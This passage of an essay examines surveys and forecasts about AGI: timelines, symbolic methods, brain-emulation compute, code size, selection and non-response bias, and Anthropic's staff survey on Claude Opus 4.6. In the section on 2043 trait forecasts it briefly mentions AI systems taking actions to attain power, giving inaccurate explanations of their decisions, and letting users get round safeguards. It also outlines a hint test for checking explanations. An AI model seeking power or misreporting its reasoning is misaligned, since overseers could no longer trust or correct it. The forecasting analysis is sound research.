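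Whether the 76% were right could already depend on the definition of AGI. If GPT-6 Astra counts as AGI, the answer depends on whether it is a scaled-up version of the approaches of early 2025. If it is, the majority was proved wrong within 18 months. If Astra doesn't count as AGI, the forecast is still open.

### How much of AGI will people write by hand?

The AAAI survey also asked about symbolic AI, in which programmers give a system explicit rules and logical statements instead of letting it learn from data. Respondents estimated the minimum percentage of symbolic techniques needed for human-level reasoning. Of the respondents, 61.8% said 50% or more, including 24.8% who said 75% or more. The other 38.2% said 25% or less.

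It isn't clear what these figures are percentages of. Suppose a language model writes a mathematical proof and a small hand-written program checks every step. The model might use more than 99% of the computing power, so by that measure the system is hardly symbolic. Yet the guarantee that the proof is correct comes entirely from the checker. One respondent could call this system 1% symbolic and another could call it mostly symbolic, even if they agreed about how it works.

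Francesca Rossi, who chaired the panel, favours roughly this kind of system. She told Brodsky about a project at IBM, where she works, in which a language model might generate an answer and a symbolic component could check whether it made logical sense. Many AAAI members work on logic and planning, so the society's survey probably attracted more people who share her view than a survey of machine-learning conferences would have.

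Four months after AAAI published these results, language models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the olympiad's gold-medal standard. They wrote their proofs in ordinary language, without a formal proof checker. If olympiad mathematics counts as human-level reasoning, the necessary share of symbolic techniques was far below 50%. Rossi's answer to such examples is that models that can solve olympiad problems may still fail at arithmetic a schoolchild could do, an inconsistency she regards as a limit of deep learning. That is a fair objection to calling the models' reasoning human-level, so the view of the 61.8% can't be judged right or wrong until people agree on what human-level reasoning is.

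### Traits instead of mechanisms

In 2023, Grace and colleagues asked what future systems would do, which avoided the problem of listing designs. For each of 11 traits, about 650 people estimated how likely it was that at least some state-of-the-art AI systems would have it in 2043. The traits concerned trustworthiness, predictability, self-direction and how easily users can get round a system's safeguards, among other things. For ten of them, the median answer was at least an "even chance" (40–60%). The median was lower for "take actions to attain power". Respondents were far from unanimous, and no more than 55% chose "very likely" or "very unlikely" for any trait.

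The words "at least some" make high answers easier to justify. If there are n leading systems and each independently has probability p of showing a trait, the probability that at least one shows it is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

An "even chance" that at least one system has a trait doesn't mean that a typical system has an even chance of having it. If each of ten independent systems has a 7% chance of having the trait, the chance that at least one has it is about 52%. Companies copy one another's methods, so real systems won't be independent, which makes the difference between the two chances smaller but doesn't remove it.

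Grace and colleagues also asked whether users of *typical* leading systems in 2028 would be able to know the true reasons for a system's choices, meaning that the AI correctly explains its internal decision-making in a way people can understand. Of the respondents, 26% answered "very unlikely", 35% "unlikely", 20% even odds, 15% "likely" and 5% "very likely". For 2043, the median respondent gave an even chance that at least some systems could "be trusted to accurately explain their actions". The estimate for 2043 may be higher because of the 15 more years of research, the looser wording ("at least some" systems rather than "typical" ones), or both.

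The 2028 forecast is the first of these trait forecasts to reach its date. Graders will need a way to check a model's explanation against what happened inside the model, but they won't need to know its architecture. One partial test is to add a hint to a problem, confirm that the hint changes the model's answer, and see whether the model's explanation mentions it. This can show that an explanation is incomplete, but an explanation that mentions the hint could still be wrong about everything else.

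## Can a poll estimate how large an AGI will be?

None of the polls of researchers described so far included a question about an AGI's size. The closest evidence is a show of hands at a 2007 workshop, a question on Metaculus and the guesses of a few individuals, most of whom weren't AGI developers.

### A show of hands about the brain

On 26 and 27 May 2007, the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford invited specialists in neuroscience, brain scanning, computing and nanotechnology to discuss whole brain emulation. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) wrote up the discussion as a roadmap, *Whole Brain Emulation*. Engineers who copied a scanned brain into software wouldn't need to understand how the brain produces intelligence, but they would have to decide how much detail to include.

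The participants took an informal poll on that question, using a scale of 11 levels that one of them, John Fiala, had introduced. At level 1, the software only reproduces what large parts of the brain compute, and at level 11 it tracks quantum interactions between molecules. Sandberg and Bostrom then estimated what most of the levels would require for a human brain.

| Level | Finest detail in the model | Storage (terabytes) | Operations per second |
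|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Average activity of groups of neurons | 50 | 10¹⁵ |
| 4 | Firing of single neurons | 8,000 | 10¹⁸ |
| 5 | Currents and voltages in small sections of each neuron | 10,000 | 10²² |
| 6 | Concentrations of chemicals in those sections | 1 million | 10²⁵ |
| 7 | Concentrations of proteins | 10 million | 10²⁶ |
| 8 | States of protein complexes | 100 million | 10²⁷ |
| 9 | Locations of those complexes in the cell | 1 billion | 10³⁰ |
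| 10 | Single molecules | 3.1 × 10¹⁴ | 10⁴³ |

The consensus appeared to be levels 4 to 6. Two participants were more optimistic about coarser models, and two thought that parts of levels 8 and 9 might be necessary, at least at first. Sandberg and Bostrom don't say how many people answered, but they thank only 13 participants by name, so four dissenters would be a sizeable minority.

The participants chose a level of detail, and the sizes came from multiplication afterwards. For level 5, Sandberg and Bostrom assumed 10¹⁵ sections of neuron, 1,000 operations per section at each step and 10,000 steps a second, which makes 10²² operations per second. (The inputs for level 4 seem to give 10¹⁹, although the table in the roadmap has 10¹⁸. The roadmap treats an error of that size as minor, since computing was getting ten times cheaper every few years.)

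The same votes are much more informative about storage than about speed, because between level 4 and level 6 the storage grows by a factor of 125 and the operations per second by a factor of ten million. Sandberg and Bostrom also estimated when $1 million would buy enough computing power. For level 4 they got 2019 by extrapolating from supercomputers and 2042 by extrapolating from ordinary computers. For level 6 they got 2044 and 2087. The 2019 date was too early, since even in 2022 level 4's 10¹⁸ operations per second would have taken more than 3,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips, at about $10,000 each.

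*Randal A. Koene on Whole Brain Emulation* (Muehlhauser, 2014) is a later interview with one of the participants, the neuroscientist Randal Koene. He said the people involved largely agreed that the roadmap wasn't a real roadmap, because it dealt almost entirely with scanning the brain's structure and hardly at all with working out what each part does. He guessed, as "strictly a hunch", that an emulation would mix levels, with more detail in some places than in others.

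A mixture sounds like a compromise, but its size is close to that of the most detailed part. Suppose 99% of the brain needs level 4 and 1% needs level 6. The emulation then needs

0.99 × 10¹⁸ + 0.01 × 10²⁵ ≈ 10²³ operations per second

That is 100,000 times as much as level 4 alone. So an answer of "mostly level 4" is of very little use for estimating running compute unless the respondent also says how much of the brain needs more detail.

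Foresight Institute's *2023 Whole Brain Emulation Workshop* (2023) reports no known comprehensive evaluation of the subject since the roadmap, so the 2007 poll has had no proper follow-up. The poll's numbers would also be irrelevant to an AGI that isn't a copy of a brain.

### Averaging answers that differ by factors of a thousand

Suppose a pollster asks four people how many operations per second AGI will need, and each has a different level in mind, from 3 to 6. They answer 10¹⁵, 10¹⁸, 10²² and 10²⁵. The arithmetic mean is

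(10¹⁵ + 10¹⁸ + 10²² + 10²⁵) ÷ 4 ≈ 2.5 × 10²⁴

The geometric mean, which averages the exponents, is

10^((15 + 18 + 22 + 25) ÷ 4) = 10²⁰

The first average is 25,000 times the second, although both come from the same answers. Only a dramatic discovery about neurons would change anyone's estimate by that much.

The arithmetic mean depends almost entirely on the answer of 10²⁵. If the other three people all changed their answers to 1, the mean would still round to 2.5 × 10²⁴. Without the answer of 10²⁵, it would fall by a factor of 750, to about 3.3 × 10²¹. The geometric mean is less sensitive to that answer, but removing it would still reduce the geometric mean by a factor of 46, to about 2 × 10¹⁸.

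Which average is better depends on its purpose. People who estimate a size usually multiply several uncertain quantities, and an estimate ten times too high is about as likely as one ten times too low. The geometric mean gives those two errors equal weight, so it better summarizes what the group thinks is typical. Someone who has to pay for the computers may need the arithmetic mean. If the four levels are equally likely and the price is proportional to the computing power, the expected bill is the price of 2.5 × 10²⁴ operations per second.

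Neither average matches what anyone in the example believes. A system that runs at 10²⁰ is too large for level 4 and too small for level 5. The pollster would do better to publish the four answers and the level behind each, so that a reader who later learns that level 6 is unnecessary could drop the answer based on it.

### How many lines of code?

John Carmack, who co-founded the games company id Software and now runs the AGI start-up Keen Technologies, predicted in early 2023 in Dallas Innovates' *Exclusive Q&A* that the source code for AGI would be "a few tens of thousands of lines of code". He estimated that the Chrome browser, by comparison, has 20 to 30 million lines. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *John Carmack*, he bet that fewer than six key insights were missing and thought each could probably fit on the back of an envelope.

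Carmack has two arguments. One is that the programs behind GPT-3, the image generator Imagen and the protein-folding system AlphaFold are each only thousands of lines long, not counting the general-purpose software they are built on. The other is that human DNA holds less than a gigabyte of information, of which he attributes about 40 megabytes to the brain.

The DNA argument gives a looser limit than Carmack suggests. At about 40 bytes per line, 40 megabytes is a million lines, so 30,000 lines would be enough only if about 97% of the brain's share of the DNA were unnecessary. Carmack says that DNA isn't "tightly coded", but nobody knows whether that much of it is unnecessary. The 40 megabytes also leave out the machinery of the living cell, which DNA needs to do anything.

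Carmack also has an interest in the answer, because he works largely outside the big laboratories and one person could write a program of this length. That doesn't make him wrong, and language models support his other argument. DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released for anyone to download in December 2024, has 671 billion parameters. The code DeepSeek published for running it has fewer than 2,000 lines and takes up less than 100 kilobytes. The parameters take up 671 gigabytes at one byte each, more than six million times as much.

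Even these two numbers depend on what is counted. The code relies on PyTorch, a software library of more than a million lines, so including the library makes the program hundreds of times longer. And DeepSeek-V3 uses only about 37 billion of its parameters for each token. If an AGI were built like this, a forecaster who had predicted 40 billion parameters and one who had predicted 700 billion could both claim to be right.

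There is a similar ambiguity in an older debate between Robin Hanson, an economist who attended the 2007 workshop, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AGI. Hanson expected people to put a lot of knowledge into AI by hand. In a passage quoted in the discussion of *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, he endorses the view that AIs learn slowly mainly because they know so little, so programmers need to code knowledge until the systems can read and ask questions for themselves. He admired Cyc, a project that had been coding knowledge this way for decades. Yudkowsky expected AI to have a compact core that would learn the rest.

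Language models support Yudkowsky's view that the code can be short, because they learn nearly all their knowledge from text. But Hanson was right that a capable system needs an enormous amount of content, which language models store in their parameters. If a pollster had asked only whether AGI would be "large", Hanson could have said yes and Yudkowsky no, and both could have been correct, because Hanson was counting the content and Yudkowsky only the code.

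In *Debating Yudkowsky*, Hanson observes that most AI researchers collect small insights, and that the existence of a small community of AGI researchers who concentrate on architecture is hardly evidence that architecture brings huge gains. People who believe that a short program could produce AGI have more reason to try to write one, so a poll of AGI developers would probably include too many of them and make AGI look smaller than a poll of all AI researchers would.

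### Can anyone calculate the shortest program?

Even if opinions are unreliable, we can't in general replace them by calculating how much code AGI needs. *Large Limits to Software Estimation* (Lewis, 2001) explains why, using algorithmic complexity, which is the length of the shortest program that produces a given piece of data. A string of a million ones has low complexity because a one-line program can print it, whereas a string of a million random digits has high complexity because the program has to contain the digits. Lewis extends the idea to behaviour, defining the complexity of a task as the length of the shortest program that performs it.

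No algorithm can find this length for every task. A search that tries all possible programs, starting with the shortest, may find one that works while shorter ones are still running. It can't rule those out, because there is no general way to tell whether a program will eventually produce the right answer or run for ever.

Proving a minimum length is also impossible beyond a certain point. Lewis sets out a theorem by the mathematician Gregory Chaitin, which works by contradiction. Take a mathematical theory whose axioms fit into N bits, and suppose that it can prove that some string needs a program longer than c bits, where c is far larger than N. Someone could then write a program that goes through all the theory's proofs in order of length, stops at the first proof of this kind and prints the string it is about. The length of this program would be about

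N + (bits needed to describe c) + k

where k is a small constant for the searching and printing. A huge number can have a short description, such as "ten to the power of a million", so c can easily be larger than this total. The program would then be shorter than c bits and would print a string that supposedly needs more than c bits. So a consistent theory can't contain such a proof.

The axioms of ordinary mathematics fit on a few pages, so if Lewis's extension to behaviour holds, nobody can use them to prove that AGI needs ten million lines of code. An upper limit on the smallest possible size is much easier to establish, because one working example is enough. If someone builds AGI in 50,000 lines, the smallest possible AGI is no longer than that, although nobody could be sure that 5,000 lines wouldn't also do. So nobody could fully score a poll about the size of the smallest possible AGI,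 but they could score one about the first AGI by counting its lines.

These results don't rule out rough estimates. Lewis shows that no method can estimate the complexity of every program to within a fixed margin, but he accepts that one might work for a limited class of programs, or up to some useful length. He recommends choosing methods by how well they work in practice. The theorems don't apply to Carmack's estimate, because he is guessing the length of a program that somebody will write, which needn't be the shortest possible. However, there is no finished AGI on which to test his method.

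Lewis gives a joke example of estimating without relevant cases. A company times its programmers on a set of exercises, finds that each exercise takes 3.7 hours on average, and promises a customer a new operating system in 3.7 hours. The company's statistics are accurate, but they don't measure how much bigger an operating system is than an exercise. Similarly, researchers could know the size of every existing language model without knowing how large an AGI will be.

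Estimates are often poor even for ordinary software. Lewis cites a study by Chris Kemerer, who applied four estimation formulas to 15 large completed projects. The errors in predicted development effort ranged from 85% to more than 700% of the true figure. Engineers who estimate early have less information. According to a well-known rule of thumb from the software engineer Barry Boehm, an estimate made before anyone has settled the requirements can be four times too high or too low.

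A full specification doesn't fix the length of a program either. In benchmarks by Tom DeMarco and Timothy Lister, which Lewis also cites, programmers wrote programs in the same language to the same specification, and the longest were ten times the length of the shortest. AGI has no agreed specification, so a factor of ten is an optimistic margin of error for Carmack's guess. With that margin, his 30,000 lines become a range from 3,000 to 300,000. This range is too wide to help plan a project, but it excludes a program the size of Chrome, so a poll on code length could show whether developers expect a small program or a very large one.

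### Working from the brain

Most people who estimate how much computing power AGI will need start either from the human brain or from the performance of existing models.

The usual brain-based method is to count signals. When a neuron fires, its signal crosses many synapses, the junctions between neurons. Multiplying the number of crossings per second by the operations needed to imitate one crossing gives the brain's operations per second. In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023), Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, starts from Joe Carlsmith's figures of 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ crossings per second and 1 to 100 operations for each, which give a total of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ operations per second. Byrnes prefers the low end of both ranges and concludes that 10¹⁴ operations per second would be more than enough for AGI.

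Byrnes's main reason is that AGI wouldn't have to imitate neurons. A laptop can multiply two numbers directly, or it can simulate every transistor in a pocket calculator while the calculator multiplies them. Both methods give the same answer, but the simulation takes vastly more computation. He thinks programmers who understood how the brain learns could reduce the computation by perhaps a factor of 100 in this way, though he admits he gives no justification for that number.

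Emulators of old games consoles show how much the computing power needed depends on fidelity. The Super Nintendo of 1990 ran at about 3 megahertz. One programmer struggled to reproduce it perfectly on a PC that ran a thousand times faster, while less faithful emulators had worked well enough on 25-megahertz machines in the 1990s. Similarly, the 2007 workshop's figures are much higher than Byrnes's because its participants were asking what it takes to copy a brain, while Byrnes is asking what it takes to do what a brain does.

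Brain-based estimates depend heavily on what their authors think matters in a brain. Sandberg and Bostrom collected older estimates, which range from 10¹² operations per second, scaled up from the retina, to 10²⁸, based on a theory that tiny tubes inside the neurons do the computing. Memory estimates differ even more. One author estimated about 1.5 × 10⁹ bits by measuring how fast people learn. Another group counted possible relations between neurons and got 10⁸⁴³² bits, far more than physics allows any brain to hold.

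Byrnes also reports the nearest thing to a modern poll on size. By January 2023, 108 people on Metaculus had forecast how much computing power an AGI on a par with humans would need five years after its first demonstration. Their median was 3 × 10¹⁷ operations per second, about 3,000 times his own figure. They were members of the public who like forecasting, not a sample of AGI developers. The Metaculus question also set a much lower standard for AGI than Byrnes, who means a machine that can do science as well as the mathematician John von Neumann. He suggests that forecasters might have expected a huge language model to meet the lower standard by brute force, which could explain why they forecast a larger computer for a less capable AGI.

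### Working from existing models

The other approach assumes that current methods will lead to AGI if developers make the models large enough, and extrapolates from how performance has improved with size. Boaz Barak used this approach in *Injecting some numbers into the AGI debate* in June 2022. He guessed that a system able to replace workers in many remote jobs might need 10 to 100 trillion parameters, compared with about half a trillion in PaLM, one of the largest models at the time.

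The data Barak had were consistent with almost any estimate of size. On BIG-bench, a large collection of tests for language models, scores had risen by about four points with each tenfold increase in parameters, and many were still below 20 out of 100. At that rate, getting from 20 to 80 would have taken 15 more tenfold increases. But PaLM had improved faster than the trend, and the AI researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein estimated that a model with 1 to 10 trillion parameters would reach expert performance on 80% of the tasks. Barak also considered the common comparison with the brain's roughly 100 trillion synapses, but saw no reason to treat a parameter as equivalent to a synapse.

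People who reject the assumption that scaling is enough won't accept any number that depends on it. In a conversation with Ngo, Yudkowsky said that GPT-3 hadn't convinced him that the same design with 300 trillion parameters would match a human. That number of parameters is three times the top of Barak's range. A pollster who asked Yudkowsky how many parameters the design would need to match a human might get no number, and leaving him out would bias the average towards the estimates of people who believe in scaling.

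The two approaches can be compared by the compute needed to run an AGI. Barak estimated that simulating a worker would take 100,000 to a million tokens an hour, or about 28 to 280 a second. At two operations per parameter per token, his models would need roughly 6 × 10¹⁴ to 6 × 10¹⁶ operations per second.

| Basis | Operations per second |
|---|---|
| Copying a brain at levels 4 to 6 (Sandberg and Bostrom) | 10¹⁸ to 10²⁵ |
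| Signals in the brain (Carlsmith) | 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ |
| Signals in the brain, with better algorithms (Byrnes) | 10¹⁴ |
| Median of 108 Metaculus forecasters | 3 × 10¹⁷ |
| Scaling up language models (Boaz Barak) | 6 × 10¹⁴ to 6 × 10¹⁶ |

Barak's range lies entirely within Carlsmith's, which might look like confirmation, but the agreement disappears when it comes to training. A system that runs at 10¹⁴ operations per second and learns for 30 years, as a person might, uses about 10²³ operations. A language model with 10 trillion parameters and the commonly recommended 20 tokens per parameter needs

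6 × 10¹³ × (2 × 10¹⁴) ≈ 1.2 × 10²⁸

This is more than 100,000 times as much. Byrnes noticed the same mismatch and has no good explanation for it. The mismatch is a reason not to treat the running estimates as evidence that researchers know how large AGI will be.

### A requirement that keeps falling

All of these estimates depend on their date, because better algorithms do the same work with less computing. In the conversation that Byrnes quotes, Richard Ngo cites an OpenAI analysis which found that the computing needed to train an image classifier to a fixed standard fell 44-fold over seven years. If the requirements for AGI fell at that rate, they would halve about every 15 months, and an estimate of 10¹⁸ operations would drop to about 4.5 × 10¹⁵ after ten years. Yudkowsky replied that he wouldn't be surprised if people could eventually run AGI on a home computer from 1995, though it might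 take them hundreds of years to get close.

Similarly, the participants who mentioned levels 8 and 9 in 2007 thought that the first emulations might need that much detail, but that later ones could use level 4 or 5 once researchers knew what to leave out. By Sandberg and Bostrom's figures, the first version needs between a hundred thousand and a trillion times as much computing power as the later one. The Metaculus question avoided some of this ambiguity by specifying five years after the first demonstration.

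The size of the first AGI may also depend more on its developer's budget than on what AGI requires, since larger models usually perform better. Barak estimated that training costs rise with the square of the number of parameters, because a larger model also needs more data. At 2022 prices, he put the cost at $50 billion for 10 trillion parameters and $5 trillion for 100 trillion. He thought a system costing more than $100 billion might never get built. By his formula, $100 billion would pay for about 14 trillion parameters. Cheaper chips and better algorithms raise this limit, but it depends on prices and budgets, which are easier to find out than what AGI requires.

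As with design, outsiders can't check a forecast of size if the developer keeps the figure secret, as OpenAI did with GPT-4's parameter count in 2023.

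## Do the people who build AI systems judge them better than others do?

The main argument for polling developers about AGI is that they often know things outsiders don't, such as the size of their own models. They see results before their employers publish them, as some OpenAI staff presumably did with the proposed Navier–Stokes proof. They may know when the next training run will start and how large it will be. They also use the newest models every day, so they notice failures that don't show up in benchmark scores.

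These advantages shrink as forecasts extend further into the future. Someone who knows a company's plans for the coming year can say a lot about its next model, but a forecast for the 2040s concerns machines that nobody has planned yet. Grace and colleagues think AI researchers are among the people best placed to make an educated guess, because they know the technology and have watched it develop. They add that researchers may lack general forecasting skill and know little about the non-technical factors that affect progress.

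The main argument against relying on developers is that people who expect AGI soon have more reason to work on it. Suppose 200 of 1,000 AI researchers expect AGI within ten years and the other 800 expect it later. If 30% of the first group and 5% of the second take jobs building AGI, there will be 60 developers who expect it within ten years and 40 who expect it later. A poll of these developers would find that 60% expect AGI within ten years, compared with 20% of the whole field, even if their work had taught them nothing about when it will arrive.

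Developers also have money and reputations at stake. Those who own shares in an AI company gain if investors believe that AGI is near. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* describes video interviews that the nonprofit Palisade Research recorded with current and former staff of the big laboratories. In one interview, Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind invites viewers to be suspicious of her because a laboratory pays her.

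Concern for reputation can also make developers sound more cautious than they are. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, wrote that many executives and senior researchers choose their words for the press "to sound sensible" but express fear in private, according to Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026). Anonymity should reduce this problem. AI Impacts promised it to respondents, but the AGI-09 poll, one of the few to reach AGI developers in the strict sense, was not anonymous.

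### When is an expert's intuition worth trusting?

In 2009 the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein published a joint article on when to trust an expert's intuition. Kahneman was known for studying errors of judgement, and Klein for studying people such as fire commanders, who often make good decisions in seconds. They agreed on two conditions. The environment has to be regular enough that the same signs usually precede the same outcomes, and the expert needs long practice with prompt, clear feedback to learn those signs. Chess players meet both conditions, but people who pick shares or forecast politics decades ahead don't, however confident they feel.

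A forecast of AGI's date meets neither condition, because AGI will arrive at most once and forecasters get no feedback until it arrives or their predicted date passes.

Developers are in a better position to judge design, at least for current systems. A researcher who changes a training method can often find out within days whether the change improves a small model. These results only partly predict how large models will behave, because some changes that help small models do nothing for large ones. Developers can build good intuitions about the next model this way, but they get no feedback on which design will lead to AGI.

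The most regular relationship concerns size. As developers add parameters, data and compute, a model's loss (a measure of how badly it predicts the next token) falls along a smooth curve. In 2023 OpenAI reported that it had predicted GPT-4's final loss from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the compute. Its developers could therefore say in advance how large a model had to be to reach a given loss. But nobody knows what loss would correspond to AGI, or whether loss is the right thing to measure, so experience with these curves mainly helps developers predict the next model.

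### Do people who aim at AGI expect it sooner?

Müller and Bostrom polled four groups separately, so comparing the groups is a rough test for selection effects. The years in the table are medians. The last column gives the median probability that machines will greatly surpass every human in most professions within 30 years of HLMI.

| Group | Replies | 10% chance of HLMI | 50% chance | 90% chance | Superintelligence within 30 years |
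|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attendees of AGI conferences | 72 of 111 | 2022 | 2040 | 2065 | 90% |
| Attendees of a philosophy-of-AI conference | 43 of 88 | 2023 | 2048 | 2080 | 60% |
| Greek AI researchers | 26 of about 250 | 2020 | 2050 | 2093 | 55% |
| Most-cited AI authors | 29 of 100 | 2024 | 2050 | 2070 | 50% |

People at the AGI conferences put the date for a 50% chance of HLMI ten years earlier than the most-cited authors did. Technical experience doesn't explain the gap, because most people in both groups did technical work. Most of the philosophy group did not, yet its date was only two years earlier than the most-cited authors' date. The AGI group stood out because its members were committed to building general AI, which fits the selection argument.

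The difference in dates is modest, however, and depends on the statistic. The mean year for even odds of HLMI was 2073 in the AGI group and 2072 among the most-cited authors. The groups are small, and anyone who belonged to two counted in both. The two groups disagreed much more about what would follow HLMI, where the AGI group's figure was 90% and the most-cited authors' was 50%.

These results can't show whether the AGI group expected HLMI sooner because of who joined it or because its members knew something the others didn't. A pollster could separate the two explanations by asking people when they expect HLMI before they start working on AGI and again a few years later. If they already gave early dates before they started, selection would be the better explanation.

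Enthusiasm also affected the headline result. AGI conference attendees made up 20% of the people invited but 42% of those who replied, and their median of 2040 is also the whole poll's median.

### What about the people who don't answer?

The error that non-response causes in an average depends on two things:

error = (1 − r) × (average of those who answered − average of those who didn't)

Here r is the response rate. Suppose people who answer give dates ten years earlier, on average, than those who don't answer would have given. With a response rate of 65%, like that of the AGI group, the poll's average will be 3.5 years too early. At 10%, the rate among the Greek researchers, it will be nine years too early. Inviting more people doesn't reduce this error if the response rate and the difference stay the same.

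Some people refuse to answer polls because of their opinions. Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher who had criticised AI research since the 1960s, told Müller and Bostrom that he wouldn't think of responding to "such a biased questionnaire" and called the exercise a waste of time. To find out whether other non-respondents shared his view, they picked 28 at random from the philosophy group and the most-cited authors and pressed them by personal email to reply, and three did. The one from the philosophy group gave a date for even odds that was decades later than that group's median. The two from the most-cited group gave dates averaging 2025, 25 years earlier than their group's median.

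Müller and Bostrom found no support for the worry that non-respondents expect HLMI later, but three people are too few to settle the matter, and the firmest sceptics were the least likely to reply when pressed. Even a reply from Dreyfus might not have changed the average dates, because Müller and Bostrom left out anyone who answered "never".

AI Impacts has a larger problem with non-response. Its response rate was 17% in 2022, 15% in 2023 and 10% in 2024. These rates aren't unusual, but they can still leave a large error. Grace and colleagues cite an analysis of 199 surveys that found a median rate of 26%, and an expected rate of about 10% for surveys sent to more than 20,000 people.

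The team therefore looked up public information on 369 people who had answered the 2023 survey and 589 who hadn't. People who worked in industry were 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents, and women were 66% as common. People with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to respond as the average invitee. Most of these traits had no significant link with the dates respondents gave for HLMI, which suggests that uneven participation didn't move the published date much.

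Region did matter. People who had studied in Asia as undergraduates were 84% as likely as average to respond, and they expected HLMI 11 years earlier than other respondents. They made up about 39% of respondents whose region is known, but would have made up about 46% if they had responded at the average rate. The average date would then have been a little less than a year earlier.

The shortage of people from industry matters more when asking whether developers judge AI systems better than others do, because it makes the survey poor evidence of what the builders of the most advanced systems think. The survey is still reasonable evidence of what published AI researchers think.

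### The dispute over the AI Impacts surveys

When AI Impacts released its 2023 results, most headlines were about the median probability of 5% that respondents gave to human extinction or a similar disaster. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* collected objections from researchers. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the AAAI, read the questions and declined to take part, objecting that some told respondents to assume that HLMI would be built, which not every researcher accepts. Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam took part but regretted it, because the survey asked about extinction without specifying how AI would cause it. Other critics noted that AI Impacts had funding from organisations linked to effective altruism, a movement that treats AI as a possible threat to humanity's survival.

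Margaret Mitchell, then chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, ignored her invitation because she doesn't usually answer strangers' emails asking her to do more work. She suspected that surveys like this attract junior people and people keen to be heard. Highly cited researchers were less likely to reply, which partly supports her suspicion. But Grace and colleagues found that neither citations nor time in the field had a significant effect on the date people gave for HLMI.

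Katja Grace, who leads the survey, replied to such criticisms in October 2025 in AI Impacts' *FAQ*. She argued that strong opinions about AI can't have had much influence on who answered:

- The invitation gave the topic only as "the future of AI progress", and the team offered each person $50 so that those with little interest in it would also reply.
- About 15% of the people who opened the survey left without answering anything, but they could see only the first three pages, and human extinction appeared only on the third.
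- Of those who answered at least one question, 95% reached the end.
- Among respondents who had thought "a little" or "very little" about the social impact of smarter-than-human machines, the median for extinction or similar disempowerment was still 5%.

The last of these is the most persuasive, because people who have hardly thought about a subject are unlikely to have joined a survey to promote their views on it. But it concerns risk, so a similar check on the HLMI dates, leaving out everyone who had thought about them a lot, would give better evidence of whether selection makes AGI look closer.

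Grace also rejected the idea that her team shaped the survey to please its funders. She said that money for this work was easy to find, and that it would be strange to spend about $100,000 on payments that reduce bias while trying to create it. This answers the charge of deliberate distortion, but people who worry about AI might still unintentionally write questions that make worrying outcomes easier to imagine.

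She accepted that some non-response bias probably remains. In 2024 the team gave non-respondents a link to explain why they hadn't taken part. Only 12 used it, and two said they wanted to prevent harm they expected from this kind of research. She suggested paying some people much more than $50 and measuring how their answers differ from the others'. That would test for bias better than another comparison of citations and employers.

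Keeping a survey invitation vague about its subject seems to be worth the effort, because people drawn to the subject may answer differently. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports how people who had chosen to attend an event on the subject at Harvard University answered nearly the same extinction question as the researchers. Before the event, their median answer was in the 40–60% band, compared with 5% among the researchers. Selection accounts for only part of the gap, because the wording and answer format differed slightly, two years had passed, and most of the audience presumably weren't AI researchers.

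Pollsters who want the views of people inside the laboratories can't easily use a vague mass invitation. Palisade Research found its interviewees through its own contacts and admits that they aren't representative, since safety teams are overrepresented and people with something to say were more willing to appear. For *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), 25 of the 182 researchers invited agreed to an interview. Ten of them came through recommendations and professional contacts, and seven through searches for papers on subjects such as "intelligence explosion". Such interviews help us learn what arguments insiders make, but they can't show how many insiders agree.

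### Asking staff about a model they already use

Developers should judge AI best when the system already exists and they work with it every day. Anthropic has used such judgements when deciding how dangerous its models are. Its 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4, which describes the model and its safety tests, includes a section on an internal survey of staff who had used the model.

By February 2026 the staff's opinions mattered much more. Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes as strong in software engineering and long multi-step tasks, did so well on most of the company's tests of autonomous work that they could no longer show what it couldn't do. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), Anthropic therefore relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The question was whether Opus 4.6 would have at least a 50% chance of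 becoming a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. Anthropic reported that the employees thought it would not, and concluded that the risk of the model automating research and development was very low.

METR found that one of the 16 respondents had never directly given the answer Anthropic reported, and it expected Anthropic to correct its report. The missing answer hardly changes the numbers, but it suggests that Anthropic had to interpret what some respondents meant, even though they were colleagues it could ask again.

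If Anthropic had drawn 15 staff at random and all of them had said no, we could be 95% confident that the share p of all staff who would say yes was below about 18%, because (1 − p)¹⁵ = 0.05 when p ≈ 0.18. That would tell us about staff opinion, but the staff could all be wrong about the model.

The incentives also differ from those in a poll about when AGI will arrive. Predicting that AGI is near can help an AI company raise money, but saying that Opus 4.6 could replace a junior researcher would have undermined Anthropic's case that the model was safe. Staff who wanted the company to succeed therefore had a reason to say that it couldn't. The staff were also partly forecasting, because they were asked what the model could do after three months of improvements to its tools.

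A direct test would be to give the model and new employees the same few months of an entry-level researcher's assignments and have senior staff grade the results without knowing who did them. This would cost far more than a questionnaire, but it would show whether the staff had judged the model accurately.

### Can programmers tell whether AI speeds them up?

METR has tested a simpler judgement of this kind, although the participants used AI tools rather than built AI models. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) studied 16 programmers who had worked on their projects for five years on average. The programmers listed 246 real tasks that they needed to do and estimated how long each would take with and without AI. METR then decided at random whether they could use AI on each task. When they could, most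 used Cursor Pro, a code editor, with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

| | Effect of AI on working time | A task that takes 60 minutes without AI |
|---|---|---|
| What the programmers expected beforehand | 24% less | 46 minutes |
| What they believed afterwards | 20% less | 48 minutes |
| What METR measured | 19% more | 71 minutes |

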